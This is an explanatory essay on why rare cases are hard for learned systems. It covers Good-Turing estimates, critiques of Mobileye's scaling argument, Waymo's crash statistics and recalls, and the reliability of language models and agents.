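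Nobody knows the probability of a case that has never come up, but it is possible to estimate the total probability of all such cases. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is

$$\text{share of new examples of an unseen kind} \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

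where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among the $n$ examples. If 20,000 kinds appear exactly once in a million examples, about 2 percent of new examples will be of a kind that the collection lacks.

To see why, suppose we remove one of the million examples at random. Its kind is missing from the other 999,999 only if that kind appears just once in the whole set, and the chance of picking such an example is 20,000 in a million. The estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

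The Good-Turing estimate is less useful for very rare dangers. It is zero if no kind appears exactly once in the data, even though unseen kinds may remain. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution. The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, but Koopman points out that the world keeps changing.

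How fast does the unseen share fall as data grows? After $n$ examples, a collection contains most of the kinds whose probability is above $1/n$. Under Zipf's law with $\beta$ above 1 and no limit on the number of kinds, these are roughly the first $n^{1/\beta}$ kinds, and all the others together have a share proportional to

$$n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1.25$ the exponent is 0.2, so halving the unseen share takes 32 times the data. This applies even to a perfect learner that needs only one example of each kind, if it learns nothing about one kind from examples of another.

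### Can common cases get in the way of rare ones?

Real learners may do worse than that. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argued that common examples can interfere with learning the rare ones. Both work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

They analysed a toy network with one hidden layer that chooses between two labels. Nine in ten examples belong to a common type for which both labels are equally correct, as when a driver could safely change lanes or stay put, but the training data records only one choice each time. The remaining tenth consists of many rare types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, each with one correct label. The network learns by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using gradients computed by backpropagation.

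For each kind of rare case, one combination of weights determines the answer. Each time the case comes up, the update pushes this combination in the right direction. A case with frequency $p$ comes up about $pT$ times in $T$ examples, so the total push, or signal, grows as $pT$.

The common examples also push on the same weights. Since their labels are random, these pushes go in either direction and mostly cancel, but not completely. After $T$ random steps, the typical distance from the starting point is about $\sqrt{T}$. Each push is also spread over $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it affects the weights for a given rare case. The total noise is therefore about $\sqrt{T/d}$, and the ratio of signal to noise is

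$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

To learn the case, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

For a network with 1,000 inputs and a case that occurs once in a million examples, the number of examples $T$ has to reach a billion, by which point the case has appeared about 1,000 times. A case ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many examples.

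At any point in training, the network has learned the kinds with a probability above about $1/\sqrt{dT}$ and fails on the rest. Adding up the share of the rest, as before, gives an error that falls as

$$T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

The exponent is half the perfect learner's. With $\beta=1.25$ the error falls only as $T^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, and cutting it a hundredfold takes $10^{20}$ times as much.

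### Does the figure of $10^{20}$ hold up?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua presented the factor of $10^{20}$ as a consequence of real scaling laws and said that "the Chinchilla law" has an exponent below 0.1. But that law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose exponent for data is 0.28. An exponent just under 0.1 matches the older fit by Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the loss that remains with unlimited data.

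The table shows how much data each published exponent implies for a hundredfold improvement.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | 0.095 | $10^{21}$ times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, toy network | 0.1 | $10^{20}$ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss above the floor | 0.28 | $1.4\times10^{7}$ times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, loss above the floor | 0.366 | $3\times10^{5}$ times |

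The exponent may be higher still. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found data exponents of about 0.5 for small transformers trained on web text. They warned that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. At 0.5, a hundredfold cut would take 10,000 times the data.

So the claim about Chinchilla is wrong by about 13 orders of magnitude. The practical conclusion holds up better, because ten million times as much data is also out of reach. Mobileye's searchable archive holds millions of hours of driving, and ten million times one million hours is more than a billion years.

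Loss also differs from the error rate. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the right one a probability of 51 percent. Its loss on that case is 0.67. If training raises the probability to 99 percent, the loss falls to 0.01, but the model picks the same answer as before. A scaling law for next-word prediction therefore can't show how quickly a car's failures will become rarer.

The toy network matches an exponent of 0.1 only because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set $\beta$ to 1.25. Their formula would need a $\beta$ of about 2.3 to give Hoffmann's 0.28. They describe $\beta=2$ as similar to natural language, but the usual figure for words is 1. At that value the formula predicts almost no improvement with more data, yet language models clearly do improve. Word frequencies may be the wrong tail, but then someone has to measure the right one before the formula can predict anything.

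Slow improvement is not evidence of a long tail. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 points, built so that none of the frequencies followed a power law. The excess loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the amount of training data.

The analysis makes two more assumptions. First, the toy network's rare labels can be arbitrary, so learning one rare case doesn't help with the next. On real roads, learning to avoid pedestrians can help a car avoid a fallen motorcyclist. Second, the noise estimate requires common examples to keep disturbing the weights for rare ones. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the hidden units for rare cases output zero on common examples, and backpropagation doesn't change a unit's incoming weights when the unit is switched off. The noise would therefore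 have to disturb those weights earlier in training, and their estimate doesn't establish how long that stage lasts.

### Does a better training procedure help?

Most large language models are trained with variants of Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam scales each weight's step relative to the size of its recent corrections, so a weight that gets only weak corrections can still change.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam. They sorted the tokens to be predicted by frequency and divided them into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every group. The researchers got the same result with handwritten digits after adding about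 10,000 artificial classes of five images each. Gradient descent learned the ten original classes and almost none of the new ones.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) proves that, in a simplified language model whose words follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the number of gradient descent steps needed grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, the number grows only with the square root of vocabulary size. Sign descent is therefore about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes, but this advantage disappears when rare words make up a smaller share of the text.

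Training with plain SGD therefore probably makes rare cases look harder than they are. But both papers measured how well a model fits its training data, which is easier than handling new rare cases. Adam may also do little about the noise from ambiguous labels, because larger steps for a weight amplify the noise along with the signal.

### Learning from a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that when data has a long tail of rare cases, a model must memorise some training examples to reach the best possible accuracy. He counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right only when it was in the training data. Statisticians nonetheless usually distrust a model that fits every training example, including the strange ones, because it may have memorised them without finding a pattern.

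Suppose only one of $n$ training examples shows a particular kind of bird. The photograph may be an outlier whose like will never appear again, or it may belong to one of the many kinds with a frequency of about $1/n$, each of which will appear about once in the next $n$ examples. The learner cannot tell which. Memorising an outlier does little harm, but ignoring a kind that appears again causes errors, so the learner should memorise the photograph either way.

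Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind, so by the Good-Turing estimate about 17 percent of new examples will be of unseen kinds. With ten equally common labels, a guess about an unseen kind is right a tenth of the time, so even the best learner gets about 15 percent of new examples wrong. A learner that doesn't memorise single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

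A model that memorises single examples may reveal something about the people in them. Training methods that protect privacy limit memorising and produce less accurate models. Feldman cites results on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. He also argues that accuracy can fall more for people from rarer groups.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text have since supported the theory, but that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. Feldman's simplest model, like the Mobileye toy model, assumes the learner cannot work out any rare kind from the others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) relaxes this assumption, suggesting that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle new combinations.

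### How often must a concept appear?

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured how the frequency of a concept in training data affects performance on it. They took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 standard tests and counted the training pictures that showed each concept and mentioned it in the caption. They compared these counts with the scores of 34 models, 10 that match pictures to text and 24 that generate pictures.

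The researchers found no threshold above which models had learned a concept. Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time it became ten times as frequent in the training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take 9,000 more pictures and the ten after that take another 90,000. The trend remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and when they used models trained only on artificial pictures.

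More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Collecting another dataset from the web would help little, because the same concepts tend to be rare across web datasets. The team built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 models tested on it scored lower than they did on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points.

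Larger models were narrowing the gap, though, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of rarity from that of inherent difficulty, since a wormsnake might be hard to recognise even with plenty of pictures.

### Remedies and what they assume

A developer can collect rare events by having thousands of cars upload only unusual scenes. In Mobileye's toy example with 1,000 inputs, a network needs a billion training examples to learn a one-in-a-million case, and about 1,000 of them show the case. If the developer collects enough examples to raise the case's share of the training data to one in 10,000, the network needs only 100,000 examples, ten of which show it. In a 2024 driving study summarised in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly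 chosen ones.

Searching a fleet for rare cases only works if some car has encountered one and the software can recognise it as unusual. Koopman also doubts that retraining always works once a company has the examples. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses, and suspects that systems trained end to end, from camera images straight to driving decisions, are hard to correct this way.

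Reweighting makes each rare example in the existing data count for more. Kunstner and colleagues found that it could improve plain SGD, but warned that it changes what the model is optimising. Giving one example 100 times the weight also does not provide the variety of 100 different examples, and if its label is wrong, the error gets 100 times the weight too.

Simulation can supply examples that no car has recorded. A simulator can render a road with debris on it by day, at night and in snow. But somebody must first think of the debris, and the simulated scene must resemble a real one in the ways that affect the car's decision. If simulated pedestrians always look before crossing, the car may learn to rely on that.

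Pretraining on broader data, such as text and pictures from the whole web, relies on rare driving cases having something in common with ordinary things elsewhere. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this on part of a collection of 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. Three general-purpose language models with no driving-specific training averaged 3.6 to 4.2 for their planned manoeuvres, compared with 2.7 to 3.5 for three driving models that don't reason in words.

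The best model, Alpamayo 2, which was trained for driving and reasons in words, scored 5.1. Most averages were still in a range that corresponds to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. The models' written reasoning conflicted with their planned driving in 50 to 97 percent of scenes, depending on the model, and the reasoning was usually better. Broad pretraining seems to give these models useful knowledge that they often don't use when planning how to drive. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in size and design.

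Mobileye's own remedy is "scenario boosting", which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, present as an alternative to collecting more of the same data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a system that always fails to recognise a motorcyclist lying in the road pays almost no penalty if this happens once in a billion scenes. Scenario boosting minimises the loss on the worst scenario instead:

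$$\min_\theta\ \max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the driving model's parameters, $s$ is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and $G(s)$ produces many variations of it. The formula averages the loss $\ell$ over those variations, so one mislabelled picture can't dominate training.

Meteor, a tool built on a model that works with both images and text, looks for the scenarios. It examines the driving model's failures and proposes a cause in words, for example that the driving model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches the archive with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and generates more scenes if it finds too few. If the driving model does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor adds them to its training data.

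This assumes that words can describe the failure, that the training data, where Meteor starts looking, already contains an example of it, and that the generated scenes are realistic. The formula ignores how often a scenario occurs, so a team that followed it literally could work on aeroplanes on the road, one of Meteor's finds, before fixing something that happens every day. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show examples of what Meteor finds but give no failure rates before and after retraining. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the claim that simply adding data is too slow.

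## Has self-driving shown that rare cases can be mastered?

Driving is the clearest test, because computers learned the ordinary part of it long ago and US regulators collect reports of what still goes wrong. In 1995 a computer built at Carnegie Mellon University steered a minivan for about 98 percent of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. Engineers spent the next thirty years working on the other 2 percent. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for every road death, so a self-driving car can drive well for a very long time before anyone knows whether it is safe.

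By mid-2026 the largest driverless taxi service, Waymo, had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same streets. But its cars still made mistakes in situations that every learner driver knows about, in some cases after a software fix.

### The forecasts of the 2010s

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by then. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

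Self-driving cars did not arrive on schedule. Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022.

Rare events set back two other companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian in front of a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the kerb, as a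 car usually should after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of a fatal crash in each mile. As with a rare case missing from a dataset, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $p$, testers need a clean record so long that a car with rate $p$ would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

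$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this in 2016 to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. If nobody died in that distance, it would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If one person died, the cars would need to cover about 435 million miles to show the same thing.

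Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. After $k$ deaths the estimate has a margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so the margin falls to 20 percent after 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They were right about testing before release. Waymo began carrying passengers after far fewer miles than it would take to demonstrate safety that way, and drove the rest in service.

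### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

To build the human benchmark, its researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which is the right comparison for a company that counts each of its own cars in a crash. In 2022 the national rate was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

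The researchers then adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 6.5. Finally, the researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes by about 47 percent, because an estimated 32 percent of these crashes are never reported to the police. They don't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

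The table's crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. Waymo shows that uncertainty in that rate hardly matters, because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from average drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
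|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The main result holds even without the researchers' correction for unreported crashes. The human drivers would then have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo would still have had 74 percent fewer. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method and the results up to 56.7 million miles, and the later figures come from applying the same method to new data. Anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation.

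Serious crashes are also becoming rarer per mile. Waymo had counted three by the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, and it counted no more in the first half of 2026, when average drivers would have had about 20. The number may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as unknown until it gets the police report.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

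Deaths are harder to judge, and Waymo does not compare them separately because it has too few miles. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles with no fatal crash would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him.

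Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault. Counting both raises the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate to 2.3 per 100 million miles. The comparison is loose, since the national rate counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads. The serious-injury figures make it unlikely that Waymo's death rate is higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for the mileage alone to rule this out.

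### What the comparison leaves out

According to Quartz, analysts note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, and that there have been too few severe crashes to conclude much about them. Critics also want more independent evaluations, since most of the data comes from Waymo or from studies done with it. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles the cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The study is still a useful check because the claims come from outside Waymo.

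Limiting a service to chosen roads is a legitimate way to make it safe, but doing so removes some of the rare cases. None of the five areas gets much snow, for example. The comparison with the average driver also favors the cars in one respect, because the human rate includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

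When the software cannot interpret a scene, the car can request help from a person in an office, who gives information but does not steer. Waymo says this remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and an outside audit found that the arrangement meets industry standards. People therefore handle some of the rare cases, and a crash rate does not show how many.

The benchmark covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The lack of freeway data is its most important gap, since many of Waymo's worst failures in 2026 happened on freeways.

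### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past one in Georgia while students were getting off. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

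In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars had long had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. An expert system could go wrong in much the same way when an engineer added a rule that was correct in itself.

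This fault also shows a weakness in adding up miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, and each version can introduce new faults. The miles driven before 20 August 2025 provided no evidence about this fault.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas officials had asked the company to suspend service around schools, but it considered the fix sufficient and declined. Austin's school district had by then documented 19 incidents, according to NHTSA.

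The next known failure in Austin was partly due to human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

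In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The incident rate may well have fallen, since the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted nearly a year and included many more miles. But incidents continued after an update that Waymo had presented as the remedy. Waymo replied that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). However, police do not cite every violation, and that period includes the summer holidays.

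### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. To prepare, it generated artificial scenarios and varied the weather and the behaviour of its own car and other vehicles, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. It also worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones within six weeks. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. By the end of June, all 3,871 affected cars had new software that recognised construction zones better,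 gave them higher priority and slowed the cars near them.

Waymo resumed freeway rides for passengers in Phoenix on 29 July, as Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo, which noted that nobody had been hurt, then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

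One of the incidents behind the ban involved a Highway Patrol traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to overtake on the shoulder. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving with lights on obviously doesn't want anyone to pass. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that rules cover only some of it.

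In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over a similar situation. The cars might not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed this when it filed the recall.

Flooded roads led to another recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps, with a final fix still in development (NHTSA, 2026). These measures reduce the number of floods the cars encounter but don't change how the cars respond to them.

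### How much to learn and how much to engineer

Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye have taken different approaches to rare cases. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and use detailed maps. Learned networks recognise objects and predict movements, and engineers add features such as making way for priority vehicles.

Tesla relies on cameras, and since 2024 its software has been mostly one neural network, trained on its customers' driving, that turns video into steering and braking. This approach should benefit most from scale, because millions of cars can supply unusual scenes. But Tesla's driverless record is much thinner than Waymo's. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and removed the employee from some cars in January 2026. By then it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, most of them minor, over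 a distance that outsiders estimated at 800,000 miles.

That was too little driving to judge the service. By Waymo's benchmark, an average driver in Austin has 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Even if Tesla's cars had driven 800,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on their injury crash rate would be 3.7 per million, too high to show that they beat the average driver. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of these crashes from the public. The crash figures it publishes for customers' cars reflect a car and an attentive driver together, so they are weak evidence about a car with nobody on board.

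Mobileye builds in more redundancy. Its design has one perception system that uses cameras and a separate one that uses radar and lidar, along with hand-written formulas for safe distances. Suppose each perception system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. If the mistakes are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing each system alone to the 10,000-hour standard takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million.

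This benefit depends on the two systems making mistakes independently. If one in a hundred of the camera system's mistakes coincides with a mistake by the other system, for example in heavy spray, both fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if their mistakes were independent. A second perception system also can't help when the car perceives the scene correctly but makes the wrong decision. Waymo's cars, for example, had already stopped for the school buses when they drove on.

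The comparison does not show which design is best. Waymo started years earlier, chose its streets carefully and spent heavily, so its lead may have little to do with its mix of learning and engineering. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye has driven close to 271 million miles without a person in the car.

### Better than average

Waymo argues that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly meets situations that one driver rarely sees, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The pedestrian figures support this. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where average drivers would have had 93. Such crashes still happen, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating one from January 2026, in which a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica.

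Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, closed lanes and police officers, unlike the cases in the theory of the long tail, which are hard because no example may exist. For school buses and construction zones, they also had reports, recordings and a fix they believed in, but more incidents followed. This gives some support to Koopman's doubt about whether retraining works once a company has the examples, though it is unclear from the recall documents how much of each fix was retraining and how much was new code.

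These failures barely affect the injury figures, because a wrong turn into a closed lane usually hurts nobody. If Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week last autumn, as they did in the first half of 2026, the 11 closed-lane incidents came to about one every 1.8 million miles. The fleet has had a serious-injury crash about once every 90 million miles. A car can enter closed lanes fifty times as often as it has a serious crash and still be far safer than the average driver, but the same mistake could seriously injure workers if they are in the lane and the car fails to avoid them.

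Waymo has shown that a system built largely on learning can beat the human average by a wide margin on streets that Waymo has chosen and mapped, but not that such a system can handle every kind of case Waymo knows about. In November 2026, for example, Waymo dealt with closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways.

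## Are language models and AI agents becoming reliable?

A robotaxi repeats the same job over millions of miles, so its crash record measures how consistently it succeeds. Most tests of language models pose each question once and report the share of right answers. That average mixes whether a system can ever do a task (capability) with whether it does the task every time (reliability).

Suppose two programs each score 50 percent on ten tasks. The first always solves the same five and fails the rest, while the second solves each of the ten half the time. If the user can't recognise a right answer, the first program is more useful, because the user can learn which five tasks to give it. If the user can recognise a right answer, the second is much better, because five attempts at any task will include at least one success $1-0.5^5 = 97$ percent of the time.

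Real models fall in between. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that, of 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

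### Invented facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answered a factual question correctly more often when more of their training documents mentioned the people, places or things in both the question and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few training documents covered. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to read along with the question, made it less dependent on what it had memorised.

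A model that lacks a fact often invents one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) linked this to facts that appear only once in the training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents mention it. An ordinary person's birthday appears much less often and can't be predicted from other people's birthdays. The Good-Turing method uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once to estimate how many never appear. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model trained just to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

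A language model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in text. According to *Innovation* (2026), which extends an earlier proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a calibrated model must generate false statements at roughly the rate of the unseen share, provided that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber unseen truths. A model that produced "I don't know" instead would avoid these errors but predict text less well, because people rarely write those words after "her birthday is".

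Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure of its answer therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, a guess earns on average

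$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points.

A comparison that OpenAI published with the paper in 2025 shows that the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The usual score, the percentage of correct answers, puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

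### A hundred steps in a row

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. If each step succeeds independently with probability $s$ and one failure ruins the task, the agent completes an $n$-step task with probability $s^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
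| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent is more reliable if it notices and repairs its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error in one step out of a hundred but fixes nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

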